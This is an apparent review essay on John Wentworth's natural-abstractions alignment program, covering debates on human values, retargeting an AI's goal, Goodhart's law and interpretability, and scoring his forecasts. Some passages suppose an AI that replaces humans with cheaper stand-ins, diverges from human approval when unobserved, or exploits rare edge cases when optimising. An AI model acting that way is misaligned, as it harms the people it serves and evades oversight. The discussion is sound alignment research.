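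In his view, an environment contains a discrete set of natural abstractions. Weak agents use some of them, and a highly capable agent can pick up nearly any of them when it needs to. An agent could do without them by simulating every quantum field, which would be accurate but take an impossible amount of computation. It could also use concepts that don't fit the world, which would take little computation but give wrong answers.

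By this standard, agents that play only one small game are too narrow to count. Another commenter noted that if A and B played on the same board, A would need B's categories to predict B's next move. This is encouraging for alignment because an AI that deals with people has a similar reason to learn human concepts. But Wentworth's reply requires a way to measure general capability without referring to convergence. Otherwise, his supporters could dismiss any system that fails to converge as not capable enough.

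In an exchange published in early 2024, another researcher applied the same objection to a gas. The researcher suggested that pressure is useful to creatures that care about large-scale events, but not to someone who cares only about the position of one particular molecule. Wentworth answered that pressure, temperature and volume are still the best summary of the gas for that person. The researcher objected that knowing the pressure doesn't help locate the molecule. Wentworth's point was that nothing else would help either, because chaos soon destroys the information about its position. So a person with an unusual goal may have no use for pressure, but having that goal doesn't give them a better summary of the gas.

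Wentworth accepts that the natural summary depends on what an observer can detect, but he expects this to matter less for highly capable agents, which build instruments to observe what their senses miss. He compares their situation to a board game in which players learn the winning conditions only late in the game. Until then, it makes sense to gather resources, information and general-purpose tools. A mind good at such games must be able to pick up new concepts as they become relevant. Wentworth thinks that if an AI developed a goal about some odd arrangement of molecules, he could understand the concept once he paid attention to it.

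This is plausible but has not been shown. The natural latent theorem does not refer to the agents' goals, which helps Wentworth's case, but it assumes that both agents model the same observations and make the same predictions. Similarities between trained networks also give the premise some support, but nearly all of those networks learned from human data.

### Love, humour and "easy to understand"

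Even if pressure and trees are natural abstractions, the things people value most may not be. One reader of the 2025 update of *The Plan* argued that love, humour and probably consciousness are natural concepts for minds built like ours but less natural for an AI. The reader added that installing these concepts wouldn't be enough, because how people's values change as they learn and reflect also depends on how their minds work. Developers would need an indirect target, such as what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The reader doubted that an AI would form this concept without being taught it, or that anyone could point a search process at it.

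Yudkowsky has a similar but broader objection. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traces most of their differences about AI to Yudkowsky's expectation that AI systems will think in alien concepts, at least where it matters. Wentworth gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance of being right, and says that if it is, a 99 percent chance of doom is reasonable. Such an AI could not reliably follow instructions, because the words would have no faithful translation into its own concepts. If it wanted to keep "humans" around, it might replace us with something that needed fewer resources and still met its own idea of a human.

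Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was less sweeping. He would not be surprised if an AI had a distinct concept of electrons. He expects less agreement on concepts that involve possible actions, and the least on concepts that depend partly on the mind that uses them. For example, whether something is "easy to understand" depends on who is trying to understand it. An AI without anything like mental effort might have no such concept, and might instead sort problems by which of seven types of method solves them. He considers human values and corrigibility "heavily reflective concepts" of this kind. If he is right, Wentworth's interest in corrigibility since 2022 doesn't avoid the problem.

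Wentworth agrees that many human values are reflective. People care about their own happiness and pain, and they want some control over their own futures. By contrast, a robot that only wants less blue in the universe could describe its goal almost without mentioning itself.

Other commenters argued that an AI can represent a feature of human minds without sharing it. To predict what people will do, a system needs some model of their minds. The researcher Lucius Bushnaq compared this to predicting students' mistakes on a maths problem, which is easier for someone who knows the right answer. People often try to describe the values they would like to have and don't quite succeed. An AI could predict these attempts better if it clearly understood what they were trying to describe.

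This is a good reason to expect an AI trained on a lot of human behaviour to contain information about human values, but a weaker reason to expect it to have a separate, usable concept of them. Playing devil's advocate, Wentworth described an AI that models the world directly as quantum fields. It could predict what anyone would say in reply to any sound from its speaker, so it could hold conversations and pass exams without using human concepts.

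One commenter replied that this AI could still follow an instruction about "the company" by predicting what people would count as the company. Another pointed out that this works only while people are present to predict. When nobody is overseeing it, the AI has to rely on its own internal stand-in for human approval, which may have matched people's reactions throughout training and still give very different answers in other situations. No real computer could run the quantum version, but an ordinary network might have a milder form of the same problem.

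Words that contain a value judgment raise a further difficulty. A reader of the 2023 version of *The Plan* gave the example of "contamination", which is bad by definition. People don't say that salt has contaminated their chips if it makes them taste better. Similarly, someone who says "I like human flourishing" is almost saying "I like what I like". Wentworth replied that a concept can refer to a person's goals without listing them, just as we can say that a change makes an agent worse off without knowing what the agent wants. The reader agreed that this is enough to understand the word. But to *maximise* flourishing, an AI would have to work out in detail what people want, including in situations unlike any in its training data.

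No existing result shows that human values are natural abstractions. Studies that compare networks with one another or with people mostly concern objects and facts. The natural latent theorem doesn't settle whether human values are natural abstractions, because many things people care about fail its redundancy condition.

### Finding a concept and trusting its edges

To retarget an AI, researchers need to know which parts of the network represent which concepts. Single neurons usually don't show this, because networks can represent concepts as combinations of neurons. In a simplified example from *The Story So Far*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". This lets a network store far more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers used other AI systems to map such combinations, and in a network of 512 neurons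 they found one that represented "God". Some people hoped that larger versions of this method would solve alignment by tracing how an AI reasons about morality. Expectations are now more modest. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explains why his interpretability team moved to what he considers a "more pragmatic vision".

Wentworth thinks researchers choose a unit that is easy to measure, such as a neuron or a direction in the network's activations, and assume that the network uses it too. When the unit seems to mean several unrelated things, he takes this as a sign that they chose the wrong one. He hopes for a "grand theorem" showing that certain structures in any trained system come to match natural abstractions in its environment. With it, researchers would know which structures to look for and what they represent. Nobody has such a theorem. The experiments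 that moved facts and words between language models show that researchers can already find and replace some concepts, but those concepts had simple names and the tests had known answers.

A reader of the 2022 update raised a different worry. Even if researchers find the concept of a tree, whether the AI does something terrible might depend on whether a palm counts as a tree, or whether a copse counts as full of trees. An AI can have a natural concept and still decide such borderline cases differently from us.

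Wentworth answered that words refer to clusters of similar things, and that a definition is only a crude attempt to draw a line around a cluster. He considered the natural abstraction to be the summary of the cluster, such as its average and spread, rather than the line. The reader objected that the summary would vary a little with the training data, and that treating trees differently from other things requires drawing a line somewhere. The reader thought most of the danger lay in cases near those lines.

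Wentworth's 2023 discussion of Goodhart's law gives a better answer. This is the tendency for a measure to stop working once people optimise for it. In the standard story, Soviet planners judged a nail factory by the number of nails and got useless tacks, then judged it by weight and got useless lumps of metal. Wentworth argues that the trouble is not that such measures are approximate. Let U be what people really want and V the AI's version of it, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If the AI chooses the option x that is best by V, and y is the option that is best by U, then

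U(x) ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε.

The AI's choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best possible one. Small errors do little harm as long as they are small for every option. The nail factory went wrong because the number of nails, though a reasonable guide in ordinary conditions, was a terrible one for the options the managers sought out.

This answers the worry about palm trees only if mistakes near the edge of a concept do little harm. They would do serious harm if the AI had to decide whether something counts as a person. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* makes a related objection, that an AI may have concepts for the things we care about, but they could be very fuzzy.

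Wentworth wants concepts that hold up under any amount of pressure, and information theory provides an example. If engineers ensure only that the radio signal leaking from a device has zero correlation with its secrets, an adversary may still recover the secrets using more complicated statistics. But if the mutual information is zero, no adversary can learn anything about the secrets from the signal. Such concepts therefore exist, but nobody has found one for human values or corrigibility.

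The natural latent theorems don't provide this kind of guarantee either, because they measure average error. Suppose two versions of a yes-or-no concept disagree in one case out of a million. The remaining uncertainty about one version given the other is only about 0.00002 bits. But a powerful planner optimising for one version may seek out the rare cases where the two differ.

### Whether a mind has a goal to replace

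Retargeting also requires the AI to have a search process whose goal researchers can replace. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted that an AI would have one in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He argued that a model that can do 10¹⁵ calculations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, and then the result depends almost entirely on how it came up with those ten. If training has shaped that process to suit the old goal, replacing the goal used in the final comparison won't change much.

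Wentworth replied that there are general ways of finding promising plans. In a maze, for example, one can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough guide, and this works for any starting point and destination. He argued that many useful rules of thumb depend on the environment and not on the goal.

Another commenter gave a counterexample from chess. The engine Stockfish is fast because it has specialised methods for judging whether a move helps to win. Most of those methods would be useless if the goal were to have as many pawns as possible. By analogy, a retargeted AI might pursue human values less skilfully than unmodified rivals pursue simpler goals. Someone else agreed that this was likely but thought it would not matter much if people could retarget all the relevant AIs.

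By the end of the discussion, Shah agreed that a network could have the structure Wentworth described, but he still expected real systems to rely more on skills specific to their training. He also preferred methods that get some benefit from weak interpretability tools, whereas retargeting needs much better tools before it is useful. For instance, if two AIs debate in front of a human judge, one could point out that the other is thinking about making pathogens.

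Shah has since agreed that near-future systems are easy to retarget in one sense, because users can change the prompt. Prompting shows that today's models can apply their skills to many tasks, but not that they have a single internal goal that researchers could overwrite, since a model's response to a prompt also depends on the dispositions it acquired in training.

A commenter on the 2025 update of *The Plan* went further, arguing that values are spread through a whole mind as habits, drives, principles and ways of reconciling them, and that changing them to something precise would be about as hard as writing a new mind. The commenter asked readers to imagine editing a person so that they would prove the Riemann hypothesis (a then unproven conjecture about prime numbers), print the proof on every planet in the galaxy and then destroy all intelligent life, including themselves. This goal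 is simpler than human values, but it is hard to think of a small edit that would produce it. Making the person enjoy number theory might lead to some good mathematics, but not to the rest of the plan. A false memory of having promised to do it all would have to keep overriding everything else the person cares about.

The best reply came from another commenter, who pointed out that people can readily plan for goals quite different from their own by asking what they would do if they held them. The resulting plans are often not much worse than their plans for their own goals, so over short periods the ability to plan seems largely independent of what a person values. An edit that started this kind of hypothetical reasoning and kept it running would direct a great deal of planning power at the new goal.

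The critic accepted that retargeting a mind could work for periods of around ten minutes, but not for a lifetime. If someone edited a clever person to work on a hard problem in number theory, then left them alone on a desert island for 50 years with plenty of food, the person would sooner or later wonder why they were doing it. An edit that prevented them from asking this might also damage their ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing, which they would need to solve the problem. After a few hours of thought, the critic became somewhat more optimistic about retargeting a mind towards a well-defined research problem, if losing about 90 percent of the effort is acceptable. Retargeting it towards human values would be harder, because the edit would have to survive whatever the AI later learned or became.

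This distinction between short and long periods seems to be the main crux. Wentworth had also said in 2022 that retargeting should basically work on an adult human, given the right tools, but that the result would be very unlike a normal person. Most people spend little of their time deliberately pursuing a goal, and the edited person would do nothing else. There is good evidence that minds can take on temporary goals, and such goals might be enough for an AI that does limited tasks under supervision. But nobody has shown that a small edit can give a mind a permanent goal. The theorems show that competent agents must contain a model of their environment, but not that they keep their goals in one place.

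### Doubts about the theory's relevance

In their 2023 review, Jenner, Lang and Chan asked whether a theory of abstraction would help with alignment even if it succeeded. They agreed that it matters a great deal whether AI systems share our concepts. If human values are natural, fairly crude methods might be enough to align an AI. If only simpler concepts are natural, researchers would at least find it easier to understand what an AI is thinking. But the reviewers were not convinced that the program's theoretical approach was a good way to find out.

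The reviewers also questioned whether abstraction has to come first. Wentworth argues that values are about high-level things, so a theory of values needs a theory of high-level things. The reviewers noted that one could make the same argument about probability, which rests on a branch of mathematics called measure theory. Yet people do a great deal of useful work with probability without knowing any measure theory. Wentworth replied that he didn't expect his view to be clear to outsiders yet, because he thought they would need to try the foundational problems themselves and repeatedly run into the lack of a theory of abstraction. That may be true, but it gives a sceptic very little to examine.

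Another hope was that the theory would help researchers define terms such as "agency", "optimiser" and "modularity". The reviewers thought this unlikely, though perhaps worth attempting because the payoff would be large. To them, these terms seemed more like mathematical concepts than physical ones such as *tree*, and the program had developed its theory for physical systems. The same difficulty may apply to corrigibility, which describes how an agent behaves towards the people who control it.

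The most concrete disagreement was about interpretability. The reviewers did not see the gap in existing methods that Wentworth described. They argued that researchers know a network's inputs, so they can trace how the network transforms them and test guesses about what each part represents. Wentworth answered that this had worked only for small, simple parts of networks, such as those that detect edges in a picture. He also pointed out that a network is itself a complete description of how it transforms its inputs, so if such a description were enough, there would be nothing left to explain. Jenner agreed that the existing successes were on a small scale.

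Jenner was still unsure how Wentworth meant to use the theory on a real network, but guessed that researchers would first use it to find a part of the network that represents a natural abstraction. They would then look at a few of the training examples that activate that part, which should be enough to tell which abstraction it represents, much as a child needs only a few examples to learn a word. Wentworth and Lorell have not yet published a method for finding such parts in a large network.

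## The leaders' yearly estimates of progress

Wentworth has published a progress update around the end of every year since 2021. The table shows what he wrote in each version of *The Plan* about the chance of success, how long the work would take, and how long remained before very advanced AI arrived.

| Year | Chance of success | Time needed | Time available | Next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
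| 2021 | Better than 50% | 8 years (private at the time) | Median of 10–15 years | Efficient algorithms in the first half of 2022; a research paradigm in about 5 years |
| 2022 | Slightly higher than before | 7 years | 9–14 years | Algorithms based on a new proof; 40% chance that the field converges in 1–2 years |
| 2023 | No figure | No figure | No figure | A simple product built on an image generator; later, a "grand theorem" |
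| 2024 | "Definitely below 50%" | No date; needs 3–4 times the current productivity | About 10 years, or 2–3 | Feedback from practical work |
| 2025 | No figure | No figure | No figure | An unidentified next "foothold" |

Wentworth revealed the eight-year estimate in the 2022 update of *The Plan*. It was a gut feeling based on his rate of progress. He allowed about three years for the core ideas and five for making them work in practice. The odds he gave publicly in 2021 were more cautious because he expected the project to overrun, as most projects do. With 10 to 15 years available, an eight-year project has two to seven years to spare, so the two estimates are reasonably consistent.

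He gave fewer numbers after that. In the 2023 version he gave odds for a rival approach but none for his own. Since 2022 he has not published an estimate of the total time needed, so the early forecasts are the easiest to check.

### Forecasts that have come due

| Forecast | Year | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient algorithms that extract abstractions from simulations | 2021 | Mid-2022 | Missed |
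| Core theory complete | 2021 | About the end of 2024 | Late |
| A settled paradigm for alignment research | 2021 | About the end of 2026 | Missed |
| The field works mainly on decoding networks' internal language (40%) | 2022 | End of 2024 | Did not happen |
| An AI winter, if excitement about reasoning models is overblown | 2024 | About the end of 2025 | No winter |
| Self-improving AI, if the excitement is justified | 2024 | End of 2026 to end of 2027 | Still open |

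Wentworth scored the first forecast himself, writing in 2022 that the algorithms "basically didn't happen". He attributed this partly to spending less time on research than he had expected. In the first half of the year, he had accepted nearly every invitation to a conference or workshop, which he later considered a mistake. He also spent time training new researchers and writing introductory arguments about alignment.

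He nevertheless said the plan was going "Pretty well!", mainly because theory had moved faster than he expected. Part of that progress was a proof that natural abstractions on certain networks have a "maxent" form. A maximum-entropy distribution is the one with the most uncertainty that still fits some known averages, and such distributions belong to the exponential families. His next step was to turn the proof into algorithms. A few months later, he told Jenner, Lang and Chan that an argument about exponential families was wrong, and this proof seems to be that argument. If so, his estimate that the work was on schedule was based partly on a proof he later rejected.

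He was more cautious about another idea from that year, which concerned grokking, where a network suddenly begins to generalise long after memorising its training data. He suspected that this was a phase change in the physical sense, like water freezing, and that understanding it was the main next step towards connecting a network's internals with the outside world. He warned that the hypothesis might not hold up for another few weeks. By 2023 he was looking to singular learning theory for that connection, and thought the people already working on it were headed in the right direction. The connection was still missing in the 2025 update.

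The core theory is behind schedule too. In the 2025 update of *The Plan*, four years after the original estimate, Wentworth and Lorell describe natural latents as "the first core mathematical piece of the future theory" and call the search for the second piece "wide open". On the original schedule, they would have finished the core theory after three years and spent the fourth on applications. The three years were never a strict deadline, though, because Wentworth expected theory and practice to overlap.

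### The paradigm that was supposed to arrive

Wentworth predicted in 2021 that alignment research would have a paradigm in about five years, meaning that its researchers would broadly agree on which questions to ask and which tools to use. He called this prediction a "crucial load-bearing part" of his argument. He used it to answer the objection that 10 to 15 years sounded too short, arguing that once the field had a paradigm, many more people could contribute and progress would speed up.

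A year later he thought the paradigm was forming. By early 2022, two other theorists, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, had arrived at roughly the problem he was working on, and researchers studying trained networks seemed to be approaching it through experiments. He admitted that many of these researchers did not yet share his view that interpretability is mainly about matching structures in a network to structures in the world. He expected them to agree fairly soon because they got quick feedback from experiments. Two years later he was still arguing the point with them in the comments on the 2024 update.

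The 40 percent forecast was not bad in itself, because he thought the convergence probably wouldn't happen within two years, and it didn't. Its Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error that squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, is 0.4² = 0.16. A 50 percent forecast would have scored 0.25. The five-year forecast is harder to defend because so much of the plan depended on it.

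The field may have settled on a different paradigm from the one Wentworth had in mind. Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, describes the prosaic approach as "more or less the standard way of thinking" in an increasingly empirical field. This approach plans for the possibility that advanced AI will come from methods much like today's, without fundamentally new insight into intelligence. It does not require a theory of abstraction first. By contrast, Shallow Review estimates that at most about ten people work on natural abstractions.

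Interpretability researchers disagree about what the basic parts of a network are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that much of the field misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. Wentworth had used neurons as an example of a unit that researchers choose because it is easy to measure, but if Cammarata is right, neurons are also a good unit to study.

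CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) takes a view closer to Wentworth's in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, arguing that researchers need "a clearer ontology of computation in neural networks". Two essays are a small sample, but a dispute this basic five years after the forecast suggests that interpretability has no settled paradigm of its own.

Wentworth had also made a weaker forecast, that he would have a workable paradigm himself even if no one else adopted it. He described the turning point as being able to answer questions such as "does this model know what a tree is?" by measurement. He and Lorell now have precise conditions for a good abstraction and a list of open problems, which is more than he had in 2021. But they can't yet make such measurements, so the weaker forecast has failed too.

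### The AI winter that did not come

Wentworth wrote the 2024 update soon after OpenAI's o1 and o3 caused great excitement. These were the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He thought everything depended on whether such models would reach "criticality", the ability to improve themselves without human help and not just in narrow ways.

His best guess was that they wouldn't, and that the excitement was "very overblown", though he was not very confident. If it was overblown, he thought AI was probably still one breakthrough on the scale of the transformer away from criticality, and that about ten years was a reasonable estimate for reaching it. He also thought an AI winter, a period when funding and interest collapse, was then likely within the next year or so. If the excitement was justified, he expected criticality in two to three years.

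No AI winter followed. People became more sceptical in 2025 that very capable AI was close, but in early 2026 many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, a podcast episode from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. This doubt among forecasters was much milder than a winter, and AI kept getting more useful throughout. A companion episode, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, lists rapidly growing AI revenue, a jump in capabilities and a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI among that year's developments.

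Because the forecast was conditional, the lack of a winter could mean that Wentworth was wrong about what would follow from overblown excitement, or that the excitement was not overblown. Suppose he gave a 60 percent chance that it was, a 70 percent chance of a winter if so, and a 5 percent chance of a winter otherwise. These numbers are only illustrative, but they fit his wording. After two years without a winter, the chance that the excitement was overblown should fall to

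(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32.

The absence of an AI winter is therefore decent evidence for the shorter of his two timelines. He might have given it more weight in 2024 if he had gone by his earlier experience. In 2021 he wrote that another AI winter would not shock him, but that the models behind that prediction had already "lost an awful lot of Bayes Points", meaning that their predictions had repeatedly been wrong.

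The shorter timeline, two to three years from the end of 2024, ends between December 2026 and December 2027, so it has not yet passed. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post from an AI safety nonprofit, gives a probability just under 30 percent that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, up from the author's earlier estimate of about 15 percent. That is a large move towards Wentworth's shorter timeline, but it still makes full automation by then less likely than not. The truth may also lie between his two cases. One reader of the 2025 update suggested that progress might continue, with about five years left before criticality, and asked how Wentworth's timelines had changed. By June 2026 Wentworth had not answered in the comments.

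The answer matters because he said in 2021, and again in 2023, that he would change strategy only when advanced AI was about 18 to 24 months away. On the shorter timeline, that moment came between December 2024 and June 2026, but he and Lorell did not change course. They may have stopped believing in the shorter timeline, or decided that theory is the best use of their time even if that timeline is right. Without a published timeline, outsiders can't tell which.

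His 2021 fallback plan has also become less practical. If he had learned then that advanced AI was two years away, he would have spent a few months making his abstraction algorithms efficient and the rest of the time applying them to interpretability. Those algorithms do not exist in the form he expected. The 2023 and 2024 updates came out on 29 and 31 December, respectively. If he keeps to that timing, the next one will come out at the end of December 2026.

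### What moved the odds

Wentworth attributes the fall in the odds from "better than 50/50" in 2021 to "definitely below 50%" in 2024 to the rest of the field, rather than to the theory of abstraction. In the 2024 update of *The Plan*, he writes that much of his optimism had come from the hope of a paradigm, that he had "largely given up on that hope", and that the odds had "gone down accordingly". He and Lorell now assumed they would have to do more of the work themselves, with help from a narrower set of people on narrower projects.

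His other posts, under the username johnswentworth, are consistent with this. He published *The Median Researcher Problem* in November 2024 and *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It* on 26 December, five days before the update.

He was more positive about the program's own results, which he wrote were "far beyond" what he would have expected in 2020 from himself and one other person. Besides natural latents, he listed a version of the theory for Solomonoff inductors, which he had wanted for years; a model of agents that had settled his most pressing questions about what kind of thing human values are; and a small theorem that he considered the best illustration of how coherence theorems should work. (Coherence theorems derive goal-directed behaviour from simple requirements of consistency.) On the negative side, he listed the failed image editor.

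A third possible cause is AI timelines, which became more sharply divided in 2024. A real chance of criticality within three years should lower the odds for a plan that needs much longer. Wentworth discussed timelines separately and didn't say how much they had contributed. In 2022 he had become slightly more optimistic, partly because his own work was on schedule, but he said the most important update of the year was probably the field's apparent convergence. His published odds therefore seem to have followed his view of other researchers more closely than his view of his own theorems.

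The program was partly responsible, though, for the field's failure to converge. In 2021 he described two routes to a paradigm. In one, abstraction would provide "the key tool for the phase transition", as the thermometer did for the study of heat, and researchers would adopt the approach because it let them measure things they couldn't measure before. The program did not produce that tool, so other researchers had little practical reason to change direction. The missed milestone of 2022 thus indirectly caused some of the drop in the odds.

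### Three to four times the productivity

In the 2024 update, Wentworth and Lorell thought they would have to be three to four times as productive to feel "basically on track". Wentworth estimated that working with Lorell had already tripled his output. By these estimates, feeling on track would require roughly nine to twelve times what he could do alone.

If "on track" meant finishing within his longer timeline of ten years, the remaining work would take 30 to 40 years at the 2024 pace. Two years earlier, he had thought seven years were left. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because he may have expected the field to speed up soon and help when he made the earlier estimate. The gap still shows how much the original schedule depended on other people.

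Wentworth considered another factor of three or four in productivity "very plausible", especially if practical applications began to provide regular feedback. One reader of the 2024 update suggested looking for that feedback in artificial life and computational biology, which already deal with similar questions, before attempting image generators and fluids. Wentworth agreed that systems biology was one of the main fields where his tools should apply, but he doubted that the fields the reader named had done much to close the gap between theory and practice. In the 2025 update, he and Lorell didn't report receiving practical feedback or give a new productivity estimate.

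The best evidence of a speed-up comes from a different source, Lorell's 2026 proof about deterministic latents. It took him about a month with large language models, whereas he and Wentworth had spent most of four months on the flawed proof. This appears to be a fourfold gain, but by then Lorell knew the problem well and had other people's numerical evidence that the conjecture was true. The gain may also be limited to well-defined conjectures, and the next advance requires someone to work out what to conjecture. A proof that people can't follow also adds little to the human understanding that Wentworth considers the bottleneck.

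### Outside verdicts

The early reception was warm. One reviewer gave the 2021 version +9, writing that it made them feel they could pursue the plan themselves and expect some progress, which they called "a shockingly high bar" for a proposed solution to alignment. A reviewer of the 2022 update gave it +4, saying the field sorely lacked people who worked full-time on an approach they were optimistic about and reported on it every year. Both reviewers praised the plan and the openness of the reporting, since there were few results to judge at the time.

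Soares was much less impressed. He wrote in 2023 that he had found Wentworth's technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" whenever he looked closely. One example was the claim that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents because they sometimes pass up a guaranteed gain. Suppose an alien offers a trade in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, followed by one in which Alice gains $3 and Bob loses $1. If each vetoes any trade that loses them money, neither trade happens, although accepting both would leave each of them $2 better off. Soares answered that two sufficiently capable people would accept both trades and settle up privately, or sign a contract beforehand. Wentworth seemed to change his mind during the conversation, and Soares gave him credit for that.

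On balance, Soares was still enthusiastic about the direction, and he had hoped Wentworth would get further with it than he had. But he made a prediction that no experiment has settled: any definition loose enough to include windows would allow a great many natural abstractions, and a mind's architecture, training and goals would determine which ones it used.

His verdict is partly out of date, because he was judging the theorems of 2021 and 2022. His most serious objection was that they held only for infinitely many variables. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, the first improvement Wentworth lists for natural latents is that they don't need infinite systems. His complaint about overselling has held up better. In 2022 Wentworth described the work as on schedule or slightly ahead, but within two years he and Lorell thought they needed to be several times as productive.

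Two readers of the 2025 update complained about the pace of progress. The first wrote that the program did not seem to be making much progress "relative to your stated beliefs of how close you are", and cited the productivity estimate. The reader argued that a theory needing only three or four times more productivity should already be nearly right, but thought this one was too simple and "probably basically useless". The reader had not followed the work closely since the summer of 2024, and asked for any concrete evidence that it would help direct an AI.

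The second reader guessed that at least 10,000 people in history had added as much to our understanding of concepts as Wentworth and Lorell, and that most of the work was still to be done. The reader might have accepted 1,000 but thought 100 very unlikely. The reader used this estimate to argue that it is implausible that any one line of work is about to produce a definitive theory, and compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy, which depends on many separate ideas.

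The first reader strongly disagreed with the 10,000 figure and ranked Wentworth third among all writers on the philosophy of alignment, after Yudkowsky and Douglas Hofstadter. The same reader ranked him somewhat lower on alignment research, behind Paul Christiano and Steven Byrnes. The second reader thought Wentworth was very likely one of the ten people who have publicly shown the best understanding of alignment. Both rated his judgment about the problem well above his mathematics of abstraction, and the first reader was not sure the mathematics was "significantly useful".
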